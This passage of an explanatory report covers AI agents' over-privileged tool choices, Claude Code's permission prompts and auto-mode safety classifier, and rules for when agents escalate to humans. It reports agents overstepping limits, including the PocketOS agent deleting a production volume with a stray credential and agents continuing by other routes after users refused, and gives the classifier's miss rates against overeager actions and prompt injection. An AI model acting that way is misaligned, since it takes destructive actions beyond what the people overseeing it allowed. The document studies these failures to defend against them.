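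Claude 4.6 Sonnet had the lowest rate of over-privileged choices, at 2.6%. The PocketOS agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a larger model from the same family that the benchmark did not include, so the two results don't contradict each other. Even if Opus had matched Sonnet's rate, it would have made 14 over-privileged choices in 544 scenarios, and a single one can delete a database if the credential permits it.

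#### The effect of repeated errors

GPT-5.2 chose a stronger tool immediately in only 5 scenarios. It did so after trying one weaker tool in 13, and after trying two in 35, when the third was still available. The rate rises faster than these counts because fewer runs reach the later stages. All 544 runs reached the first choice, so the 5 immediate cases are about 0.9%. Since 18 runs had already ended in an over-privileged choice, at most 526 can have gone on to try two weaker tools. The 35 cases are therefore at least 6.7% of the runs that did.

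Yang and colleagues suggest that repeated failures make the agent less confident in weaker tools. The experiment can't confirm this because it measures only which tools the agent calls. Switching methods after two errors is often sensible, and the standard instructions allowed the model to retry or try other tools and didn't mention privilege. The results therefore show what models do by default, rather than how often they disobey a rule.

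A developer can still act on the finding by including temporary tool errors in tests. These errors are common in real systems, and a test in which every tool works will miss most of GPT-5.2's over-privileged choices. Error messages also matter, because a model told that a service will return in two minutes has a reason to wait. But the message in the enrolment example did ask the agent to retry, so a good message is not enough for every model.

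ToolPrivBench gives the agent permission to use all six tools, whereas nobody had given the PocketOS agent the token to use as it did. A developer can fix the problem in the benchmark by removing the stronger tools from the list. This would not have helped PocketOS, where the stronger tool was a command and a stray credential.

#### Prompting and training

General safety training did not reliably help. Yang and colleagues tested two small models before and after AgentAlign, a training method that teaches agents to refuse harmful requests.

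| Model | Harmfulness score before and after | Over-privileged choices before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral-8B | 67.4% → 10.5% | 68.8% → 62.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.9% → 6.7% | 50.4% → 60.7% |

Both models became much less willing to help with harmful tasks, but Qwen made more over-privileged choices than before. This makes sense, because enrolling a student is a harmless request, and a model that has learned to refuse harmful ones has no reason to refuse it. The danger is that the agent will use more power than the task needs.

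The researchers then added the principle of least privilege to the model's instructions, telling the agent to prefer the tool with the fewest permissions and, after an error, to retry or try an equally limited tool before a stronger one. This reduced over-privileged choices in the three small Qwen models they tested, but less so after weaker tools had failed. The instructions covered that situation, so the result is further evidence that written rules are least dependable when the agent runs into difficulty.

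Training on the specific behaviour worked better. The models first learned from 1,994 example conversations in which an agent compares permissions and stays with the weaker tools. They then practised on 1,199 further requests and received a reward for each attempt, before small adjustments for length and efficiency:

- 1 for completing the task with weaker tools only;
- 0.3 for trying every weaker tool first but not completing the task with those alone, even if a stronger tool then completed it;
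- −1 for using a stronger tool before trying every weaker one;
- 0.1 in other cases.

Training reduced Qwen3-8B's rate of over-privileged choices from 64.9% to 27.0%. After training, the rate was 39.7% for Qwen3-4B and 18.9% for a version of it that writes out its reasoning first. The models lost little general ability. The largest drop was Qwen3-4B's, from 79.4% to 76.1% on a test of whether a model chooses suitable tools.

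The improvement may be smaller outside the simulator. The researchers used separate requests for training and testing, but in both, the weaker tools failed on the first call and worked on the second. A model could therefore do well by learning to try every tool twice, which would not help when a weaker tool stays broken for an hour. The model also still makes an over-privileged choice in more than a quarter of scenarios, so it needs limits that hold whatever it decides.

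A language model wrote all of these scenarios, and the tools return prepared text. The researchers excluded tool descriptions with words such as "dangerous" or "emergency", which are common in real administrator tools and might deter a model. Real tools also overlap less exactly, so an agent may have good reason to think that the weaker one can't do the job. Because each of the six tools has to complete the request by itself, none of them transfers the task to a human. ToolPrivBench therefore can't show whether an agent that keeps meeting errors would ask for help if it could.

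## Claude Code: asking a person to approve each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally stopped before almost every change and waited for the developer to approve or reject it. The program did this automatically, without relying on the model to ask for help. This is an approval rather than a transfer to a human. In August 2026 Anthropic dropped this design as the default and published evidence that people approve nearly everything.

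### What runs freely and what waits

The original design, now called Manual mode, treats actions differently according to the kind of tool. The table follows Anthropic's documentation.

| Action | Does the developer have to approve it? | How long "don't ask again" lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Read or search files | No | Does not apply |
| Run a shell command | Yes, except for a built-in set of read-only commands | Permanently, for that command in that project |
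| Create or change a file | Yes | Until the session ends |

The Supabase attack began with a permitted read, so allowing reads without approval carries some risk. But in Manual mode, the agent would normally need a shell command or a web request to send the data out, and the developer would see a prompt to approve it.

The prompt for a shell command shows a short description, such as "Run the test suite", and the command, `npm test`. The developer can approve it once, approve it and stop further prompts for the same command, or reject it. If the developer adds a comment to a rejection, the model receives the comment as the reason and the agent continues; otherwise, the agent stops.

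Developers can also settle some answers in advance by writing rules:

```json
{
  "permissions": {
    "allow": ["Bash(npm test *)"],
    "ask": ["Bash(terraform apply *)"],
    "deny": ["Bash(git push *)"]
  }
}
```

With these settings, the agent runs tests without asking, needs approval before it changes cloud infrastructure with Terraform, and cannot publish code with `git push`. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and applies the first rule that matches. A broad deny rule therefore overrides a narrower allow rule.

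The program enforces these rules regardless of the model's output, but it does so by matching the text of a command. Anthropic warns that a deny rule covers only the usual way of writing a command and is not a security boundary. Progent's word-matching rule for SQL had the same weakness.

A sandbox gives firmer protection than asking for approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced one for Claude Code. The operating system limits the files and network addresses that a command can reach, so a sandboxed command cannot change a file outside those limits, even if a tired developer would have approved the change. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, sandboxes are hard to maintain because developers have to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Developers also still need another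 way to decide whether the agent should deploy new code to production, since that task has to reach outside the sandbox.

### What people do with the prompts

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. Most requests are probably harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too, so the approval rate alone doesn't prove that users are careless. But a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and about 62% of users had either used that mode or turned off prompts for a shell command.

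To test whether people notice a dangerous request, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment built for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm because only the displayed text had changed.

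The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Auto mode, the automatic check that Anthropic has since made the default, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The published totals also determine how far the two overlapped:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

Both checks together would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone. The testers caught about 5% of the commands that auto mode missed, so in this study a person added very little protection beyond auto mode.

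Early in a session, testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands. After 50 or more prompts, they rejected about 5%. This decline fits approval fatigue, in which people pay less attention to requests as they see more of them. But fatigue can't explain most of the misses, since about five in six testers approved the dangerous command even early on. They may not have understood it or cared much about a project that wasn't theirs.

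Approval prompts can be hard to understand. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 incident reports and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these, users had let actions through automatically, and in 31 the prompt gave them too little information. For example, a prompt for `python3 setup.py` looks routine, but approving it runs whatever code the script contains.

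Surveys of developers who use these agents suggest that the problem extends beyond paid testers. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) found in *Let the Agent Do It?* that 47.7% of respondents said they read permission requests carefully, while 20.6% approved them by default. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval* and found that 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review.

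Developers who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code were hardly different, at 61%. This matters because a code review can't reveal a deleted database or a leaked password that left no trace in the code. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents, 70% often approved something without close review, compared with 43% of the others. The difference remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

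### Approving a plan instead of a call

People pay more attention when the agent asks them to approve a whole plan. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of single permission requests.

In plan mode, the agent reads files and explores the project, then writes a plan of the changes it proposes. It normally can't edit the source code until the developer approves the plan. The developer can approve it and let auto mode check the individual actions, approve it and review each edit, or send the agent back to keep planning. They can also edit the plan in a text editor. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a similar option in Amazon's Bedrock Agents, where a person can change the arguments of a proposed action instead of only accepting or refusing it.

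A plan is easier to judge than a command because it describes the purpose of the work in ordinary language, and the developer usually has an opinion about how to do it. It also arrives once, before the agent has done much. Many of the rejections behind the 39% presumably concern a poor design or a misunderstood request, and Anthropic did not test plans with a hidden danger, so the figure doesn't mean that people catch dangerous plans.

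Approving a plan also can't replace checks on later actions. The agent at PocketOS decided to delete a volume only after it met an obstacle, so a plan written at the start would not have included the deletion. Plan approval is useful for catching a wrong goal or an overcomplicated method, which are common problems. Of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed, 65% had stepped in because the agent misunderstood the task or went in the wrong direction, and 34% because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

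### How auto mode decides

Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the replacement in March as an option for one plan. Auto mode sorts actions into three groups:

1. Reads and searches run at once, as do commands covered by a narrow allow rule. Auto mode ignores allow rules so broad that they would permit any code.
2. Edits to files inside the project also run at once, because the developer can review and reverse them with Git.
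3. Other actions go to a classifier, a second language model that decides whether to allow them. These include most shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic withholds the agent's own explanations so that a persuasive justification can't influence the decision. The classifier judges whether the user authorized an action, which is a stricter test than whether the action would help with the task. For example, a request to "clean up old branches" doesn't authorize the agent to delete branches from a shared server, because the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer.

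When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer approach without working around the block. It may also ask the developer for permission. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approvals. In an unattended run, where nobody can answer, the program ends instead.

Code counts the blocks, so returning control to a person doesn't depend on the agent. But if the classifier wrongly allows a deletion, the count doesn't change and nobody is alerted. The person who regains control also sees the same kind of prompt that most testers approved, although a series of blocks gives them a reason to read it more closely.

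A refusal can also be ambiguous. Salerno and colleagues interviewed a developer who had rejected several requests from a coding agent. The agent then stopped asking and continued in another way, and he couldn't tell whether the new method respected his refusals. The researchers suggest that a program let users distinguish between refusing one action, such as reading a password file, and ruling out every approach that needs the password.

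### Auto mode's error rates

The classifier works in two stages, a quick one that leans towards blocking and a slower one that rechecks the actions the first one flags. Anthropic published results for the original version on three sets of actions.

| Test | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff | Harmless action blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
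| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

In an overeager action, the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorized. The second stage greatly reduces needless blocks but lets more dangerous actions through. Anthropic calls the 17% miss rate "the honest number", and it is the most relevant figure for a case like PocketOS. It is based on only 52 examples, though, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%.

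In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a proposed code change as permission to overwrite the project's history. Checks on the airline policies had the same difficulty determining whether a customer had consented.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) independently tested auto mode in April, using 128 tasks in which the user's aim was clear but the permitted scope or the level of risk was not. Auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went too far, partly because the classifier does not review edits inside the project, which made up 36.8% of all changes. Of the 160 actions the classifier did review, it missed 70.3% of the dangerous ones and blocked 31.9% of the harmless ones.

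Ji and colleagues point out that these figures don't contradict the 17%, because they deliberately chose ambiguous tasks. Everyday requests are often clearer, but some are vague, and auto mode's results depend heavily on how vague they are. Anthropic has changed the classifier several times since April, so the current version may do better.

### How far to trust the comparison with people

Anthropic tested its own product and has a commercial reason to prefer fewer interruptions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a post on the company's website, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the old default. In August, Anthropic left auto mode optional for Enterprise customers and on cloud platforms to give administrators time to review it. By late November, interactive sessions started in auto mode on every plan, except in organizations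 that use Anthropic's settings for US health-privacy law.

The tester study may make people look worse at reviewing commands than they are. Testers had no code of their own to lose, and a developer might read a command more carefully if it could erase their company's data. But testers could also have been more careful than usual because they knew they were being evaluated. Every command in the comparison was dangerous, so a reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%, and the results couldn't show how often either side would block harmless work.

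The gap between 13.6% and 89% is too large for these doubts to explain fully, at least for people who approve commands one after another. The study doesn't show how auto mode compares with an expert who reviews a few important changes. Anthropic wrote that switching from careful manual approval to the original version of auto mode was arguably a step backwards, and it still recommends that developers review high-stakes production changes themselves.

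Data from real use are harder to interpret. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session did and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

But users chose their own mode, and some choose manual approval because the work is dangerous. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode when a session involves production infrastructure. If many developers do the same, manual sessions will have more serious accidents even if people review the actions well.

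Anthropic also commissioned outside evaluators to test auto mode against prompt injection, and reports that none of 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models. With permission checks switched off, only 0.09% of attempts on average succeeded against its latest models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that it missed 11% of the dangerous commands in the tester study, and he wants more independent confirmation of the injection results. He still prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm.

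### Results from people who are not developers

People did much better in an experiment without shell commands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages.

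| Who decided | Prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 18.0 | 59.6% |
| A model, which passed some actions to the person | 10.0 | 53.9% |
| Rules that the person wrote in advance, which could allow, forbid or ask | 10.9 | 39.6% |

The prompts described each action in plain language, including the amount of money or the recipient. That may be one reason people blocked far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's study, but the two experiments also differ in the actions, the participants and the number of prompts.

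Showing people fewer prompts did not by itself make them stricter. In the second group, the model passed all seven unrequested actions to the person, who approved 46% of them. Some of these approvals were probably deliberate, since most people were happy for the assistant to call the airport and confirm a flight. Others had more serious effects, and 16 of the 44 people let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet.

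Rules written in advance gave the weakest protection because people mostly put off the decision. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, then approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about. Yan recruited some of this group later than the others, so the comparison is not fully randomized.

### When an approval is worth asking for

Asking about every write takes up a person's attention with changes they could easily reverse. If an agent edits 40 files in a project under Git, the developer can inspect all the changes together afterwards and restore any file. Claude Code has a mode that automatically accepts edits inside the project but still asks about most other commands.

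Suppose a long session contains 1,000 harmless actions and one that would delete a production database. If the program asks about all of them, the dangerous request may arrive after hundreds of routine ones, when the testers in Anthropic's study caught only about 5% of dangerous requests. If a classifier with a 0.4% false-alarm rate sent the developer only the actions it blocked, the developer would see about four harmless requests and probably the dangerous one. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) similarly argues that a reviewer who gets 300 requests nominally provides more oversight than one who gets five, but may produce a worse outcome.

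Approvals make more sense for rare actions that nobody can undo, because a short wait matters little compared with the possible loss. A person may also know something the agent doesn't, such as whether a customer still needs an old database. Developers seem to want this kind of check. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 65% wanted the agent to check in before changing critical, production or security-sensitive code.

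An ask rule still forces a prompt in Claude Code's auto mode, so a company could write ask rules for production deployments and leave routine commands to the classifier. The platform manager at Garner Health, a healthcare technology company, told Vorwerck that he had configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people, which nobody can reliably take back.

The prompt also has to show the person what the action could damage. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether an action can be reversed and how, with a stronger warning or an extra confirmation if it can't. At PocketOS, a useful prompt would have had to name the production database as well as the volume's identifier.

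## Act or Escalate: an experiment on when models pass a decision to a human

An agent that never asks a human can repeat the same mistake with thousands of customers, but asking about every decision would save nobody any work. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives a rule for when an agent should ask and tests whether language models follow it. The rule compares the harm from a mistake with the use of a person's time. τ-bench's transfer policy does not make this comparison.

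### The cost rule

Suppose an agent has decided how to handle a case, and *p* is the probability that it is right. A wrong action costs *c_w*. Passing the case to a person costs *c_l*, the value of that person's time. A right action costs nothing. The expected costs are then:

- (1 − *p*) × *c_w* for acting, because the agent is wrong with probability 1 − *p*;
- *c_l* for escalating, whatever the value of *p*.

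Escalating is cheaper when *c_l* is less than (1 − *p*) × *c_w*. Dividing by *c_w* and rearranging gives the rule, which is to escalate when

*p* < 1 − *c_l* / *c_w*

If a review costs $10 and an error costs $40, the threshold for acting is 1 − 10/40, or 75%. An agent that is right 70% of the time would lose $12 per case on average by acting, so the $10 review is cheaper. At 80%, it would lose $8 and should act.

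If a wrong action would permanently delete a customer's records, at a cost of $10,000, the threshold rises to 99.9%. An agent that is right 99% of the time would lose $100 on average by skipping a $10 review. A shop therefore needs a separate threshold for each kind of operation, because the confidence that justifies refunding a parcel may be far too low for deleting an account.

Making an operation reversible lowers its confidence threshold. If a 48-hour delay like Railway's reduced the cost of a wrong deletion to $200 of lost business, the agent would need to be only 95% sure to delete without asking. Without a delay, the threshold is 99.9%, which in practice means always asking, because a company would have to see about 3,000 correct decisions in a row before it could be 95% confident that its agent was that accurate.

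### When the agent's confidence or the human is wrong

The rule assumes that the agent's confidence is calibrated, meaning that 80% of the decisions it is 80% sure about turn out right. An agent that overestimates its accuracy by 10 percentage points behaves as if the threshold were 65% instead of 75%. It would act on a case it has a 66% chance of getting right, at an expected cost of $13.60, when a review would cost $10.

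The rule also assumes that the human is always right. In the experiment this is true by definition, because the correct answer is whatever a person decided. In a shop, staff make mistakes too. The following extension is this report's own step. If the human errs with probability *h*, escalating costs *c_l* + *h* × *c_w*, and the agent should escalate when

*p* < 1 − *h* − *c_l* / *c_w*

With a $10 review, a $40 error and staff who are wrong 5% of the time, the threshold falls from 75% to 70%. This is a special case of a principle in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026), under which a system defers only if the expert's expected loss plus the cost of asking is lower than the system's own expected loss.

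The extension applies to a transfer, in which the person decides the case from scratch. A person who only approves or rejects the agent's proposal helps by catching its errors, and the testers in Anthropic's study rejected only 13.6% of dangerous commands. At that rate, even if the agent were certain to be wrong, a $10 review would prevent an average of $5.44 of a $40 loss, so the review would cost more than it saved.

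Staff time also costs more when staff are busy. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) adds a queue to this kind of rule and assigns a cost to each case waiting for an expert. If one more case costs a busy team an extra $6 in delays, the threshold for the $40 error drops from 75% to 60%, while the threshold for the $10,000 error drops only from 99.9% to 99.84%. On a busy day the shop could let its agent settle more small refunds, but hardly any more deletions.

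The timing of a transfer also matters because an agent usually makes a series of decisions. Lin and colleagues point out that an irreversible step removes options, so a transfer is worth most before that step. Waiting may show whether the agent really needs help, but it also risks the agent taking the irreversible step or the customer losing patience. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026), a field experiment at Alibaba, found that a human takeover helps less once a customer's mood has worsened.

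### How the experiment worked

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models from four families on recorded human decisions in four main domains:

- whether a hotel guest kept or cancelled a booking;
- whether a lender approved a loan;
- whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment as toxic;
- which of two films a user rated more highly.

Each model first read a case and predicted the human's decision, with a one-sentence reason. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to implement it or escalate. The models had no tools and no person received the case, so the experiment measures when models choose to escalate, not whether escalating helped.

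In most runs, the model also received a signal about how accurate a prediction was likely to be. For a loan, the signal might be that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700, according to a decision tree (a simple statistical model). The researchers could then vary the accuracy and see how the model's choice changed.

All eight models escalated less as the accuracy rose. To compare them, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju fitted a straight line to each model's escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50%. The last column below uses the cost rule to show how much an error would have to cost for that threshold to be correct, if a review cost $10.

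| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time | Matching cost of an error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | $21 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | $23 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | $53 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | $67 |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | $111 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | $125 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | Over 100% | None |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Over 100% | None |

A value over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% even for a prediction that is certain to be right, which no cost of error would justify. The other thresholds can't be judged right or wrong, because the standard instructions did not mention costs. The line is a rough summary, since some models' escalation rates rose and fell unevenly.

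Model size did not predict the escalation threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but GPT-5-mini was far less cautious than the smaller GPT-5-nano. A shop that switched from GPT-5-nano to GPT-5-mini to get better answers might find that its agent had almost stopped passing cases to staff, although nobody had changed the instructions. The shop should therefore measure the escalation rate again whenever it changes models.

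### What the models assumed about their own accuracy

The researchers estimated each model's confidence from how often it escalated. They measured its escalation rate without the accuracy signal, then found the signalled accuracy that had produced the same rate. For example, if a model escalated 30% of cases without a signal, and also 30% when the signal indicated 85% accuracy, they inferred that it estimated its own accuracy at 85%. This assumes that removing the signal changes nothing else. A model might also escalate more because the prompt looked incomplete, and the method would then underestimate its confidence.

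The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 conditions (66%). Each condition paired one model with one group of cases, such as applicants with a high credit score. The models' estimated accuracy averaged between 76% and 97%, while their actual accuracy averaged between 75% and 80%.

Averages hide some of the error. GPT-5-mini estimated its overall accuracy at 80%, close to the actual 78%, but it underestimated its accuracy by as much as 38 points on loans and overestimated it by as much as 27 on toxic comments. A company that checked only the overall figure would conclude that the model was well calibrated, and then get too many escalations on loans and too few on toxic comments.

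Overconfidence and caution were also largely separate. Mixtral 8x7B gave the highest estimate of its own accuracy, 97%, but still escalated most of the time. Correcting a model's confidence would therefore not be enough to make it escalate at the right point.

### Stating the costs and training the model

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two models to the 75% threshold. They told each model that a wrong answer costs four times as much as escalating, let it reason longer before answering, or did both. The table shows how often each model's choice followed the cost rule.

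| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Standard instructions | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Costs stated | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

The scores in the first and third rows make those models look worse than they are, because the models weren't given the costs that determined the right choice. The second row is more informative because Qwen was given both the costs and the accuracy, yet it did hardly better until it could reason about them. Even with this information and reasoning, it made the wrong choice about one time in five.

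Fine-tuning, or further training on examples, worked much better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on written calculations that start with the accuracy given by the signal, convert it to an error rate, multiply that by the relative cost of an error and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The trained model chose correctly in 98.3% to 100% of cases, including on films, which were not in the training data.

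Without the signal, its score fell to about 84%. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but it made up the accuracy, usually somewhere between 75% and 85%. Even the 84% overstates how well it did, because it includes cases where the exact accuracy hardly matters. When an error costs 50 times as much as a review, the threshold is 98%, and any estimate near 80% leads to escalation. When an error costs four times as much, the threshold is 75%, at the bottom of the made-up range, and the model chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time.

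The training thus taught the model a calculation that ordinary code can do in one line:

```
if p < 1 - review_cost / error_cost: escalate()
```

A reliable value for *p* is hard to get, but a developer who has one should put this line in the program that runs the tools, where it applies regardless of what the model decides.

### Why a real agent seldom has an accuracy signal

The decision trees in the experiment were trained on large sets of past cases with known outcomes, including 119,390 hotel bookings. A shop might build similar records for common decisions, such as refunds for late parcels, by counting how often staff agree with the agent. It would have no such records for unusual cases, where the agent most needs help. At PocketOS, for example, nobody had a record of how often the agent was right about deleting volumes.

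The obvious substitute is to ask the agent how confident it is. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 100 programming tasks. After a coding agent finished, a second agent built on the same model inspected the result and estimated the chance that it was correct. The average estimate was 73% for GPT-5.2-Codex, but the true success rate was 35%. The figures were 61% and 27% for Claude Opus 4.5, and 77% and 22% for Gemini 3 Pro.

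If a shop applied the 75% threshold to Gemini's average estimate, the agent would act. At the true rate, the expected loss from acting would be $31.20 per task, about three times the cost of a review.

Asking for estimates during the task did not help much either. The estimates usually fell as the work went on, but by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts. Telling the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the overconfidence by up to 15 points but roughly doubled the cost per task. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this only lowered all the estimates and did not make the model better at telling good work from bad.

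*The Confidence Dichotomy* (2026) found that tools for gathering evidence, such as web search, systematically make agents overconfident. Lin and colleagues tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps and found that the agents' stated confidence did not consistently predict success better than the step number alone.

Training can improve the estimates. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small Qwen model to state, at every step, the chance that the whole attempt would succeed. If *c* is the stated confidence and *Y* is 1 for an eventual success and 0 for a failure, the main part of the reward is

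1 − (*c* − *Y*)²

This reward is highest on average when the model states the true probability. If an attempt has a 70% chance of success, a model that states 70% earns 0.79 on average, while one that states 100% earns only 0.70.

In a simulated household, the average gap between the model's stated confidence and its actual success fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 after training. The trained model could predict from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was worse at telling a good attempt from a bad one at the same task. This would help a shop send hard cases to staff at the start, but would be less useful for noticing when an ordinary case has begun to go wrong. The result comes from a small model in text-based games, so a company would have to repeat the training and testing on its own work.

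Checking the agent's stated confidence against completed reviews takes fewer resources. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, the system uses experts' answers to estimate how accurate the model is at each level of confidence. A shop that tried this should also send staff a random sample of the cases where its agent reports high confidence, because otherwise it would learn little about the mistakes in those cases.

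### Options between acting and a full transfer

So far the agent has had only two choices, but in many cases it needs just one fact from a person and doesn't have to hand over the case. The *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard that the company Brightbeam AI published in June 2026, defines messages for several kinds of request. The table applies three of these kinds to a shop.

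| Message | Example | Who has the case afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Typed question with a default | "Which of these two orders does the customer want to cancel?" | The agent |
| Declared abstention with a reason | The returns policy and a sale notice contradict each other | A person or group that can settle the point |
| Handoff | A disputed refund that only staff may decide | The member of staff who accepts it |

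#### A typed question with a default

The agent sends a question with a short list of answers, a deadline and a default that applies if nobody replies. In one of CHAP's examples, an assistant for employees asks HR whether parental leave is the same for adoption. The options are yes, no and "needs-case-by-case", which is the default. A staff member answers in thirty seconds, and the assistant saves the answer for the next employee who asks.

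If a quick question takes $1 of staff time to answer instead of $10, the cost rule's threshold for acting without asking rises from 75% to 97.5% for a $40 error, so asking makes sense much more often. The default answer needs care because the agent follows it when nobody replies. If an agent asks whether to delete an account and the default is "yes", it will delete the account even if the person is away and never saw the question. For anything irreversible, the default should be to wait.

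#### A declared abstention

When an agent abstains, it states that it should not make the decision and gives a category, such as insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. CHAP records this separately from a timeout or a failure and opens an escalation. The category helps find the right person, since a manager can authorize a larger refund but may not know what happened to a parcel. If abstentions for one reason become more frequent, a tool may be missing or a policy may be unclear.

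#### A handoff

CHAP's handoff includes a summary of each task, its status, the next action, any blockers and the policy limits that apply. CHAP's main example is a change of shift between human operators, but an agent could send the same message. The recipient must accept the handoff before the system reassigns the work.

CHAP defines a format for these messages but doesn't determine when an agent should send them. Shahid and colleagues leave the calibration of confidence to whoever runs the system, but one of their example policies requires a full review of ordinary work below 70% confidence and only a spot check between 70% and 85%. Gemini 3 Pro's average confidence in its code was 77%, although only 22% of its work was correct. Code rated at that average would get only a spot check under this policy. CHAP still lacks an empirical evaluation, which Shahid and colleagues list as future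 work.

### Whether agents ask when they can

A question tool protects against a wrong guess only if the agent notices that it is guessing. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 300 programming and database tasks with essential information removed or obscured. For example, a task might ask for the number of "quick pit stops" without defining "quick". The agent could call `ask_human()`, and another language model supplied the missing fact if the question was relevant.

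Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7% of the database tasks in at least one of three attempts when given all the information, but only 39.3% when it had to ask for missing facts. GPT-5.4 fell from 86.0% to 17.3%. On programming tasks, no model solved more than 9.4% when it had to ask. The GPT models mostly asked too little and relied on assumptions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro asked more on database tasks but often about the wrong thing. On Scale AI's *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* leaderboard, the later Claude Opus 4.7 scored 27.7% across both kinds of task and Opus 4.6 scored 24.3%, a difference within the margin of error.

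Each task needed three to five facts, and an agent failed if it missed one, so the agents look worse in these scores than they would on tasks with only one missing fact. Trinh and colleagues also showed that a smaller model could learn to ask better questions and solve more tasks, and the improvement carried over between programming and databases.

People got better results from an agent designed to ask them for input. *Human Tool* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that treats the user as a tool the agent can call. A profile lists the user's capabilities, the information only they have, and the decisions that need their authority. The agent divides up the task and calls on the user when a step needs one of these. It keeps control throughout, so these calls are questions rather than transfers.

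Thirty-two people took part, half of them planning trips and half writing story outlines. Each person worked once with this system and once with an ordinary assistant that left them to direct the work. Both systems used GPT-4o.

| | Ordinary assistant | Human Tool |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans: accuracy | 72.66% | 86.72% |
| Stories: score from a language model | 58.56 | 68.38 |
| Stories: share of comparisons won, with human judges | 37.1% | 61.1% |
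| Stories: mental effort | 87.9 | 70.6 |

Trip planning also took less effort, but not by a statistically significant amount. The gains may not all come from asking questions, because the system also guided people step by step and used a warmer tone. Some participants felt "carried along" by that guidance. The sessions lasted 15 minutes, and mistakes had no real consequences.

The setting was also close to ideal for the cost rule. The user was present, answered at once and was the best authority on their own preferences, so *c_l* was small and *h* was near zero. Both would be higher for a staff member handling a stranger's disputed refund, who has to read about the case first and may still decide it wrongly.

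### What a transfer call should contain

Better information in the transfer reduces both the time staff need and their chance of error. τ-bench's free-text summary leaves the model to decide what to include. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends five parts: the original request word for word, what the agent has done and failed to do, the reason for escalating with evidence, the saved state of the work, and suggested next steps. A shop could combine this list with CHAP's fields in a schema such as the following:

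```json
{
  "name": "transfer_to_human",
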